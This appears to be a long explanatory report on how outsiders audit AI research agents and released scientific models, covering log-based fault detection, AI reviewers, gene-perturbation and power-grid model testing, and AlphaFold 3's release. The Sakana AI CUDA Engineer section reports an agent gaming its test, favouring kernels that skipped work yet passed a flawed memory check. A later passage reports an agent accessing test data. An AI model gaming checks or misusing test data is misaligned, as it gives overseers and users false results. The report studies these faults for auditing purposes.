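With access to the agents' code, the auditors stopped Agent Laboratory partway through hundreds of runs and fed invented scores to the selection step, which they could not have done with only the finished papers. But they could not test The AI Scientist v2 exactly as released. Its default model for writing code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer available, so they replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini.

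### What the logs added

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they used 200 projects, half of them faulty. The auditor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, which was given a description of the fault to look for. It first received only the paper, then the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper only | Correct verdicts, paper, logs and code |
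|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaking test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78.3% of the faulty projects, up from 47.0%, but it still wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. That false alarm rate is a serious problem if faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 papers had a fault, an auditor with these rates would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 285 others, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

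The auditor received the logs and code together, so these figures do not separate their effects. The researchers also introduced some of the faults themselves. For instance, the agents had not leaked test data, so the researchers edited the code to create leaks and changed the logs to match. Faults that agents produce on their own may leave less evidence in the code and logs, or none.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

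Sakana AI also built an agent whose most impressive results turned out to be false. The AI CUDA Engineer writes kernels, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but few engineers can write good ones. The agent used several language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a standard software library, into kernels for NVIDIA's chips. It then generated variants, discarded those that gave wrong answers, and used the fastest of the rest as examples for the next round.

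In February 2025 Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) repeated the claim but noted that some of the kernels were bogus. The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), said the agent matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 operations, with a median speedup of only 1.52 times on those. It also claimed gains of 50 times or more on a few operations. Sakana released about 30,000 kernels with their code, timings and error messages, including 17,481 that had passed its correctness test.

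Outsiders found the problem within days by running the released kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* mentions a user who timed one kernel with a reported 150-fold speedup and found a threefold slowdown.

Sakana traced the false results to a memory exploit in its evaluation code. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on another kernel-writing model, explains a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used. The checking program ran the PyTorch version first, then the new kernel, and compared their answers. But the new kernel's output could end up in the same memory that still held PyTorch's correct answer. A kernel that did only part of the work would leave the rest of that answer in place and pass. Kevin's developers fixed the flaw by running the new kernel first.

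The agent could exploit the flaw without understanding it. The search favoured the fastest kernels that passed, so a kernel that saved time by skipping work and still passed could beat every kernel that did the work.

Sakana's own checks had not stopped this. The false kernels had passed the automatic comparison, and Lange and colleagues wrote that they had also checked the top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the test. They knew that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had removed trivial and abnormal tasks from KernelBench, but they kept the original set so that others could compare results. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana had also run its timing test twice and got wildly different results, which was a warning sign.

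The company quickly updated its report, crediting the X user @main_horse with helping to identify the exploit and saying it occurred in "a small percentage of cases". By 24 February, the company's statement referred to "a number of cases", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* reported the chief executive's preliminary estimate that the real speed gains would be closer to 10% to 100%. The abstract of the updated report still included the claim of 50-fold gains.

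A fuller correction followed in September 2025. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a new version of the agent and a stricter benchmark. On 200 of the old KernelBench tasks, the new agent achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when the tasks that a kernel could exploit were excluded. Sakana's web page for the project now shows this paper's abstract in place of the original claims.

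The outsiders needed only the kernels and a suitable chip to repeat the timings, not the language models that wrote the kernels or the agent's own code. The company could have hired one engineer to do the same before the announcement, and would probably have found the slowdown. If it had published only the list of speedups, experts would have been suspicious but unable to prove anything.

Other teams still have to guard against the same problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested kernels written by seven leading models and concluded that tests must stay hidden to prevent this kind of exploitation. It also found that the reported gains depended heavily on which PyTorch baseline was used, and that 28% of the best model's kernels had higher peak memory use, which a table of speedups would not show.

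### Whether anyone can read the logs

Users of X had good reason to examine the AI CUDA Engineer, because a 150-fold speedup is hard to believe, but most results are less conspicuous. An engineer can inspect the source code of a fixed program, such as a power-grid model, once on behalf of all its users, but an agent writes new code on every run. Its logs can reach millions of lines, more than any reviewer will read.

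Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that the gap between what agents produce and what people can check could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in five years. The forecast is weak because it extrapolates from the length of tasks agents can complete, not how much research they publish. The proposed response doesn't depend on the forecast. Automatic checks would cover everything, people would read a random sample and anything flagged, and only high-stakes claims would get a full human review.

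Other AI systems can do part of that work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that saves every action, along with the code and data at that point. Separate audit agents can search this record, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun an analysis. When the researchers inserted errors, an audit agent scored 96.5% on F1, a measure that falls if the auditor misses errors or raises false alarms. Scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists reviewing by hand.

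The developers ran these tests on their own system, whose records they had designed for auditing, and inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. But the audit agents also found a real fault, which was that DiscoveryAgent had accessed test data while developing a model. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the access and repeated the work. Luo and colleagues had looked for this fault in the two older agents without finding it. This November 2026 paper still used The AI Scientist v2 for comparison, and it came last at classifying variable stars, with a balanced accuracy of 63.4% against DiscoveryAgent's 86.2%.

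### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The simplest automatic check, whether the agent's code ran to the end, misses a great deal. *Beyond Execution* (2026), an audit of 30 AI attempts to reproduce research, found two main faults that this check cannot detect: incomplete execution (53.3%) and unannounced changes to the experimental method (20.0%).

A better check traces each number in a report to the file it came from. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested such a check on reports with known errors. The check caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason. The AI CUDA Engineer's speedups would probably have passed the tracing check, because the timing error was already in the records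 and the report repeated it.

AI auditors do less well on code. On scientific programs, Dong's auditor flagged 87.7% of the faulty ones but also 68.7% of the correct ones. It flagged some correct programs because they were written for one step of a problem and did not solve the whole problem. After Dong reworded the task to focus on the step, false alarms fell to 36.0%, but detection also fell, to 72.8%. On ordinary programs that had already passed a set of visible tests, eight readings together caught only 30.0% of the remaining faults. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on the instructions and the kind of code, and are hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms.

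Comparing a paper with its code is also difficult. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, and the best of 22 models found 46.7% of them. The models had particular trouble with details that the paper left out. *Dude* (2026) suggests that this is because a model usually takes a claim from the paper and looks for the matching code, so it overlooks anything that appears only in the code. Undisclosed use of a smaller dataset, as in Luo and colleagues' study, is such an omission. *Dude* had better results with separate agents that start from the paper and from the code and then compare their findings.

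*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the reviews. About three-quarters of the papers came with code, which the AI reviewers could open. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. One AI reviewer found that a chemistry program did not protect against a type of input that would make its central calculation fail, and confirmed this by running the calculation.

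The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, often because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods or lost track of material spread over several files. Losing track of material matters for logs, which are much longer than most papers. Adding AI reviewers may also help less than adding people, because two AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans.

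In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a Claude agent review 72 student statistics projects, with permission to run the code. The agents reported errors that the student reviewers had missed, especially programs that ran but computed the wrong thing. One disease model counted recoveries instead of new infections. Another project tested its method on simulated data instead of the real data. The researchers did not verify every finding, and an AI system did most of the sorting.

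All four agents missed 271 problems that people raised. Over half concerned what the statistics meant or whether the argument was coherent, as when students rejected a hypothesis and then drew an unjustified conclusion from the same result. An AI reviewer with the code might therefore have noticed that an agent had swapped its dataset, but a person would still have to judge whether the experiment answered the question.

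None of these checks requires the logs to be public. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code with every paper an AI agent produces, and a journal could keep them confidential when they contain patient data or trade secrets. According to Mo, no major journal yet requires authors to submit such logs, so outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to release.

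## Cell-biology and power-grid models tested from released weights

A model that predicts how a cell or a power grid will respond performs the same calculation each time, unlike an AI research agent, so an auditor with its weights can run it on a test its developers did not report. Specialists have done this with models of gene activity and electricity networks. Others test protein-structure models in a similar way, although one of those, AlphaFold 3, first appeared without its code.

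### Switching genes on and off

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, and biologists call the amount of RNA the gene's expression. To learn what a gene does, they use the gene-targeting tool CRISPR to raise or lower its activity, then measure how the expression of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test in a laboratory. Researchers could use a model that predicted the results to decide which of these experiments, known as perturbations, were worth doing.

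Several groups have trained foundation models, large networks meant to serve many purposes, on gene expression in millions of cells. The developers of two of them, scGPT and scFoundation, claimed their models could predict the effects of perturbations. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested both, along with two other deep-learning models (GEARS and CPA) and three foundation models not designed for this task (scBERT, Geneformer and UCE). For those three, they added a simple linear step that turned the model's internal representation of a cell into expression values.

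They compared all seven with two deliberately simple baselines. One always predicts no change. The other, the additive baseline, predicts the effect of activating two genes by adding up their separate effects:

expression with A and B = expression with A + expression with B − expression in untreated cells

Expression here is on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each step is a doubling, and a third gene's expression is 5 in untreated cells, 6 when gene A is activated and 7 when gene B is activated. The additive baseline predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 when both are activated. A alone doubles the third gene's output and B alone quadruples it, so the baseline predicts that the two together multiply it by eight. The baseline needs no training and uses no data on pairs.

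The data came from an experiment in which biologists activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then used them to predict gene expression for the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random divisions of the pairs. To score a prediction, they squared the difference between predicted and measured expression for each of the 1,000 genes most active in untreated cells, added the squares and took the square root. A prediction that was off by 3 for one gene, off by 4 for another and right for the rest would have an error of 5.

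All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The result was the same when the researchers scored other sets of genes, and when they used a correlation that measures how well a model predicts the pattern of changes, regardless of their size.

Adding two genes' separate effects works well for most pairs because most pairs do not interact. A model would be more useful to biologists if it found the exceptions, where two genes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects, which the additive baseline can't predict. The researchers found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, but none of the models was better at finding them than the baseline that always predicts no change.

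That baseline can find interactions because the combined effect often falls short of the sum of the separate effects, and the baseline's prediction differs most from that sum when the separate effects are large. The models also mostly predicted shortfalls. They rarely predicted that a pair's combined effect would exceed the sum, and were even more rarely right when they did. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary with the perturbation.

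### Genes the models had not seen perturbed

The second test concerned single genes whose perturbation was missing from the training data. It used three datasets in which biologists had lowered gene activity. One baseline was the average result of all the training perturbations. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y is the table of measured expression, and b is each gene's average across the training perturbations. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each perturbed gene. The model fits only W, a ten-by-ten table that links the two descriptions.

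None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline. The researchers left out CPA, which cannot handle unseen perturbations, and scFoundation, which needed genes that two of the sources had not measured.

They then used the descriptions of genes that scGPT and scFoundation had learned as G in the linear model, and GEARS's description of perturbations as P. With these, the linear model did as well as or better than scGPT and GEARS did with their own prediction steps. The two foundation models had therefore learned something useful about genes, but it was not consistently better than what the linear model could extract from the training data. A linear model whose P came from a separate set of perturbation experiments performed best.

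The developers had compared their models with weak baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with CPA, with a prediction of no change, and with a method that spreads an effect along an inferred network of genes. The linear model in scGPT's evaluation seems to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. The average of the training perturbations, which takes one line of code to compute, would have been a harder test.

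Outsiders reported the problem the same year *Nature Methods* published scGPT and scFoundation. The audit's preprint, *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects do not yet outperform simple linear methods*, appeared in September 2024. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code that ran them. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so they reported the original results. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cell lines. They also limited fine-tuning to three days, which gave scFoundation only five passes through the data. *Systema*, a separate study of ten datasets, found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

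### The replies

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) replied that the negative results came largely from the metrics. They prefer metrics that clearly separate a good reference prediction from an uninformative one, such as an error measure that gives more weight to genes whose expression changed.

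Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in the November talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, answered that every metric has a drawback. If the score covers all genes, noise can hide the effect. If it covers only the genes that changed most, it leaves out those that should have stayed the same, so a model is barely penalized for predicting changes everywhere. Perturbed cells also often differ from untreated ones in ways unrelated to the particular gene perturbed, so a model can score well on correlation by always predicting this shared difference.

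The most extensive reply came in February 2026 from GenBio AI, a company that makes its own biological foundation models. Cole, Huizing and colleagues tested more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (2026). Most of the tests used a simple method that predicts the effect of an unseen gene by averaging the measured effects of the genes most similar to it. The models differed in how they described genes, and therefore in which genes counted as similar.

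Cole and colleagues also found little benefit over simple baselines on single-gene data from the K562 activation experiment, but they found clear differences on Essential, a larger collection with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. In K562 cells, the best description of genes closed 77% of the gap between the average baseline and the limit set by experimental error. A model combining many descriptions reached that limit in two of the four cell lines.

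The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. All ten of the best descriptions in GenBio AI's main ranking came from existing biological knowledge, such as databases of protein interactions, annotations of gene function and written summaries of genes. Foundation models trained on gene expression, the kind Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had tested, did worse in the GenBio AI study too, and their results varied widely. scGPT's description clearly beat a simple statistical summary of the cells, while Geneformer's ranked below the average baseline. None of the top ten came from the company's own models, which makes it less likely that commercial interest shaped the result.

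The amount of data also matters. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used two of the four cell lines in Essential, but their versions of the datasets contained fewer perturbations. Cole and colleagues did not test pairs of genes, so their study does not challenge the finding about the additive baseline.

### Rerunning the dispute

Because the models, the data and the auditors' code are public, a third group could test both sides' methods in the same way. In October 2026, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues compared eight methods on six datasets in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*. They included the 2025 linear model and used scFoundation's descriptions of genes. Some of their methods used a random forest, an older technique that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows six of the eight methods, scored on the genes that changed most.

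| Method | Squared error × 100 (lower is better) | Correlation × 100 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest with gene-function annotations | 12.7 | 54.8 |
| Random forest with scFoundation's descriptions | 11.8 | 51.9 |
| Average of the training perturbations | 12.4 | 48.9 |
| Linear model from the 2025 audit | 14.3 | 47.7 |
| GEARS | 16.5 | 45.2 |
| No change | 14.6 | 33.2 |

The results are mixed. A foundation model's description of genes improved predictions only when a simple method made them, and annotations compiled by biologists worked about as well. The linear model did worse than in the 2025 audit, perhaps because that audit scored the most active genes instead of the most changed ones. Panagopoulos and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, so tuning might change the ranking.

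They also found a flaw in a common scoring method. Many models produce one prediction per perturbation, while an experiment measures many cells. Evaluation software often copies the prediction until the numbers match, then runs a statistical test as if each copy were a separate cell. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this makes the test statistic about 7.6 times larger without adding any information. Under this method, a baseline that contains no information about the perturbation showed "significant" changes in 69.2% of cases. For one metric that relies on this test, the winner changed in 86.7% of comparisons when the researchers scored thousands of genes instead of 50.

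The argument continues with newer models. *OCCAM* (2026) reports that its model came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 once simple baselines were included. On one unfamiliar cell line, all five trained models had average errors more than ten times that of a baseline that used the untreated average. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the question is badly posed because an overall average mixes the roughly 40% of cases that simple baselines come close to solving with the cases where a better model could help.

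### One power grid described in thirteen ways

In the gene audit, the researchers could compare each prediction with a measurement. A test of power-grid models showed that an auditor can also find faults without knowing the right answer.

Grid operators have to decide how much power each station should produce. They want the cheapest plan that meets demand without overloading a line or letting voltages go out of range. Finding that plan is called the AC optimal power flow problem, and solving it in full can take hours for a large grid. Microsoft's GridSFM estimates the answer in milliseconds. On 13 May 2026 the company released a version called GridSFM-Open under a permissive licence, with its weights and the code to run it.

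Microsoft's information page for the model, *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026), reports tests on 54 grids. The model's plans differed in cost from a conventional solver's by a median of 2.4%. Microsoft also tested whether the model could detect demands that no plan could meet, and whether its estimates gave a solver a useful starting point. Microsoft did not report whether the model's results changed when a file described the same grid differently.

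Peng and Nair (2026) tested this later the same year in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*. Metamorphic testing can find faults in a program without a correct answer for comparison. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and if the output does not change as expected, the program has a fault.

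Suppose a small grid has three connection points, which engineers call buses. A file lists them in the order 1, 2, 3, and a model predicts voltages of 1.02, 0.99 and 1.00. The tester then lists the same buses in the order 3, 1, 2 and updates every line and generator to match. The model should return the same voltages in the new order: 1.00, 1.02 and 0.99. If it returns 1.00, 1.05 and 0.97, its prediction for bus 1 has moved from 1.02 to 1.05 even though the grid has not changed.

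Eight of the thirteen changes affect details such as numbering, order, the stored direction of a line or the file's reference point for angles. The other five describe the equipment differently, for example by replacing a line with two parallel lines that together behave the same way, or by adding a customer who uses no electricity. Peng and Nair specify when each change leaves the problem the same, and they checked samples with a conventional solver. They withheld one combination of grid and change because the solver's costs differed by about seven times their very strict limit.

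### Seventeen configurations

Peng and Nair tested 17 configurations. Two were trained models that had been released: GridSFM-Open and LUMINA-2M from Argonne National Laboratory. The other 15 had random weights, and most were simplified networks that isolated a particular design choice. An untrained network's predictions are useless, but testing it can show whether its design guarantees the same answer for equivalent files.

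Every configuration failed at least the same six of the thirteen tests, including the one with the customer who uses no electricity. The threshold for failure was strict, an average difference of one part in a million in the model's own units. But when Peng and Nair made it a thousand times looser, every configuration still failed at least four tests.

Some of the differences were large. The table gives the median change in the cost of GridSFM-Open's plan, as a share of the solver's cost.

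| Change to the file | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| Reorder the generators, loads or similar equipment | Almost 0 |
| Renumber the buses | 2.2% |
| Reverse the stored direction of a line | 4.0% |
| Reorder a table of lines or other connections | 23.4% |
| Put two unconnected grids in one file | 50.2% |

These figures aren't losses an operator would face, because the plans also broke physical limits and were unusable as they stood. Some of the grids were smaller than any in GridSFM-Open's training data. Even so, a model whose answer depends on the order of a table may do worse on a user's files than its published accuracy suggests.

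### The faults in GridSFM-Open

Peng and Nair traced most of the trouble to the software that prepares a file for the network. When they shuffled the rows after this preparation, the predictions stayed the same. They then read the source code and found an indexing bug and three questionable choices.

The bug occurs when the software joins its lists of lines and transformers. If a grid has 100 lines, the transformers should be numbered from 101. The code shifts their numbers by the count of lists already joined instead of the count of items in those lists, so transformers can get numbers that belong to lines.

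The other three faults make the network's input depend on arbitrary details:

- The software summarises each bus's electrical distance from up to 64 landmark buses, and it chooses these partly by their position in the file.
- It records only the direction of an estimated flow. When the flow is almost zero, rounding error can decide the direction.
- It describes the loops in the grid in a way that depends on the order of the rows.

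To test this diagnosis, Peng and Nair renumbered the buses of a 500-bus grid and replaced parts of the prepared data with the matching parts from the original file. Replacing the first group of features left the discrepancy almost unchanged, at about 30.5 on their scale. It fell to 0.00005 when they also replaced the data that link lines to loops. For some other changes to the file, large differences remained after the same replacements.

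Peng and Nair propose a fix for each fault, but nobody has yet tested a repaired model. The trained network may have adapted to the faulty input, so a repair could make it less accurate until someone retrains it.

They also tried training models on re-described grids. This lowered LUMINA's error on such grids by 41.9%, but raised the error of one of the other three models by 3.2%. A third model seemed to improve by 87.0%, mostly because they had prepared its input with different numerical software from that used in training. When they changed only that software, the original version's error rose about sevenfold. An auditor who had the weights but not the exact software could easily have blamed the model for that error.

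A model can fail a consistency test even when all its answers are acceptable, because a grid can have more than one workable plan. It can also pass by giving the same bad answer every time. Microsoft says that GridSFM-Open is for research and should not be used to run a grid without extensive validation. If a user gives its estimate to a conventional solver as a starting point, a poor estimate may mainly slow the solver down, since the solver still has to find a plan that meets the limits. Inconsistency matters more if planners use the model alone to screen thousands of possible failures.

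### Running the model and reading its code

Neither audit needed everything that the developers had released, and narrower access would have been enough for several of the findings.

| Finding | What the auditors used | Narrower access that could have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models predicted gene pairs less accurately than simple addition | Models they could fine-tune and run | An interface that allowed fine-tuning |
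| A linear model worked as well with scGPT's description of genes | Numbers taken from inside the model | An interface that returned those numbers |
| GridSFM-Open's answers depend on how a file describes the grid | A fixed version they could run | A hosted version that did not change |
| The designs do not guarantee consistent answers | Code for the networks, run with random weights | Confidential access to the code |
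| GridSFM-Open has an indexing bug and three unstable features | Source code and control of the prepared data | Confidential access to both |

The gene-pair result might have been possible with even less access. The additive baseline uses only public measurements, so anyone could have made a basic comparison if the developers had published their predictions for the held-out pairs. Public weights were more valuable in the later dispute, when several groups wanted to test many models under the same conditions. If each model had been behind a different company's interface, each group would have had to negotiate access and hope that no version changed during the study.

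For the power-grid models, Peng and Nair accept that a hosted version can replace the weights if it stays fixed and its inputs and outputs are documented. Hosted access would have revealed that GridSFM-Open's answers change when the buses are renumbered, but not why. Knowing about the inconsistency is enough for a user to avoid relying on the model, but someone who can read the code can also propose a repair.

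### Signed results from closed developers

Peng and Nair propose a shared format for test results from developers who will not release their weights. Each developer would run the public tests privately and publish a signed or hashed record. The record would state which tests applied to each grid, whether a conventional solver had confirmed that the two files were equivalent, and how far the model's answers differed, including the worst cases. Customers could then compare closed models.

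A digital signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the developer tested the model it sells or reported every run. As a safeguard, the developer could publish a hash of the weights before an outsider chooses the test grids. The outsider would still need a way to confirm that the results came from those weights.

Microsoft's release announcement, *GridSFM*, also describes GridSFM-Premier, a larger version for grids of up to 80,000 buses that is not openly released. According to the summary of the technical paper, also titled *GridSFM*, the two versions share an architecture. Premier may therefore have some of the same faults, especially if it prepares its input with the same code. Microsoft could run the thirteen tests on Premier and publish the results, or give Peng and Nair access to a fixed version.

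## AlphaFold 3, first published without its code

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without its code or weights, and for six months other scientists could use it only through a website. Scientists could download and modify its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands (small molecules that bind to proteins, as many drugs do). DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off company that designs drugs.

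*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the model on PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 known protein–ligand structures. A prediction counts as correct if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and true atom positions is less than 2 ångströms, slightly more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) puts AlphaFold 3's accuracy on this benchmark at about 81%. AutoDock Vina, a conventional docking program that fits ligands into a protein by estimating physical forces, reached about 60%, even though its users had specified which part of the protein to search.

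### Six months with only a server

The server allowed ten predictions a day and only certain ligands. Outsiders could try a protein with a strand of DNA, but not with a new drug-like molecule, although accuracy on such molecules was one of the paper's central claims. DeepMind also published pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the program that a computer cannot run, and the model's predictions for the PoseBusters benchmark. Because the true structures are public, anyone could recompute the score from those predictions and catch a scoring mistake, but they could not check how the model did on molecules its developers had not tested.

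Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that scientists could not verify the paper's claims, in an open letter to *Nature* titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The group expected it would take months to turn the pseudocode into a working program, and doubted that anyone could then fully validate the copy. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought a paper that disclosed this little belonged on a company website, not in a scientific journal. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

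*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the journal in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal tries to make code available but accepts exceptions, and that editors weigh many factors, including biosecurity. When it makes an exception, the journal works with authors on alternatives, such as giving reviewers pseudocode. Reviewers can use pseudocode to judge whether a method makes sense, but not whether it is as accurate as its developers report.

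After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

### The case for holding it back

DeepMind's stated reason was partly commercial. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, an extract from *Nature*'s news coverage, reports the company's view that the server struck the right balance between research access and its commercial interests. This is a serious argument, because all the training data was public and the company's advantage therefore lay in the model's design and weights. Isomorphic was already using the model with pharmaceutical companies, and a competitor with the weights could have used the same tool without paying to develop it. DeepMind had also given academics a free service and a detailed account of the method, and it could have withheld both.

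*Nature* raised the issue of biosecurity. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave this as its reason for withholding the code. However, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) mentions consulting more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry. The concern is that a model of how molecules bind to proteins might help someone design a toxin, or alter a virus so that antibodies no longer attach to it. The operator of a server can refuse suspicious requests and shut the service down, but nobody can recall weights once they are released. A developer might therefore reasonably wait until it understands the risks.

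That is a better argument for delaying the release than for refusing the code to a reviewer, who could have examined it in confidence. The delay also gained little time, because the start-up Chai Discovery released a similar model, Chai-1, in September 2024, before DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's code.

### Weights for academics

DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the code for running the model. Only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024) reported that approval took two to three days.

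Approved academics could now test any molecule, run thousands of predictions and alter the proteins. They could also study the model's internal activity, as the 2026 paper *AlphaInterp* did. But they could not repeat the PoseBusters test under the same conditions, because DeepMind had used a separate version whose training data stopped in September 2019 to exclude all the test structures. The version outsiders have tested was trained on structures released up to September 2021, which could include some of the benchmark.

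Meanwhile, other groups used the published description and public data to build their own versions. Besides Chai-1, these include Boltz-1 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Protenix from the Chinese company ByteDance, and OpenFold3 from an academic and industrial consortium. All of them predict the protein and the ligand together, which researchers call co-folding. Outsiders can download the models' weights without applying to DeepMind.

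### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

The most thorough test of whether these models generalize beyond their training data came from Basel and first appeared in February 2025, three months after DeepMind released the weights. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after September 2021 and ran AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on them. A prediction counted as correct only if it met the 2-ångström limit and also got the distances between protein and ligand right.

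Each structure's similarity to the training data was the share of the binding pocket that matched, multiplied by how much the ligand overlapped with its counterpart in the training data in position and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matched and the ligands overlapped by 50%, the similarity was 40%. All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate than the others overall.

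To check whether the unfamiliar structures were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the true shape of each protein. It did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar structures, so the physics of binding did not explain the models' difficulty with the unfamiliar ones. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar structure in the training data. For familiar structures, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when judged only by the 2-ångström limit. The copying method can't be used in practice, because picking the most similar structure requires knowing the answer, but its accuracy suggests how much of the models' success could come from recall.

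The study also changes how to interpret DeepMind's original result. By this measure, 87% of the PoseBusters structures were more than 50% similar to something in the training data. DeepMind had kept the test structures out of training, but a new structure can be nearly identical to an old one. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters reports the optimists' reply that most drug discovery involves familiar kinds of protein, where the models do well. That is a fair defence of the models' usefulness, though not for a laboratory working on a new kind of target.

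### Binding sites that no longer exist

To test whether the models' predictions follow basic physics, Masters and colleagues destroyed the site where a ligand binds. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its true position. They then replaced every amino acid that touches the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the attractions holding the ATP there. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and an independently designed model, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, all still placed the ATP in the same site. When the researchers filled the site with bulky amino acids instead, some models still placed the ATP near its original position, with atoms overlapping.

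CDK2 was in the training data, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a structure that wasn't, and three of the four models again kept the ligand in place. They then altered the binding sites in 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on all of them. In more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly, AlphaFold 3 left the ligand in the same position. Its confidence score was little help in identifying these cases.

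The researchers did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, so a few of the ligands might still bind. The models were also trained on structures in which the ligand had bound, and they must output a position for it. Even so, a chemist who wanted to know whether a mutation would make a virus resistant to a drug could get a confident but wrong answer.

Other physical errors are easier to see. Many molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and the wrong form can be useless as a drug. Abramson and colleagues reported handedness errors in 4.4% of their PoseBusters predictions. On the larger Basel set, 16% of predictions failed a handedness check, and 23.4% had protein and ligand atoms too close together. The Basel figures combine all four models, so they do not measure AlphaFold 3 alone.

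### Structures nobody had published

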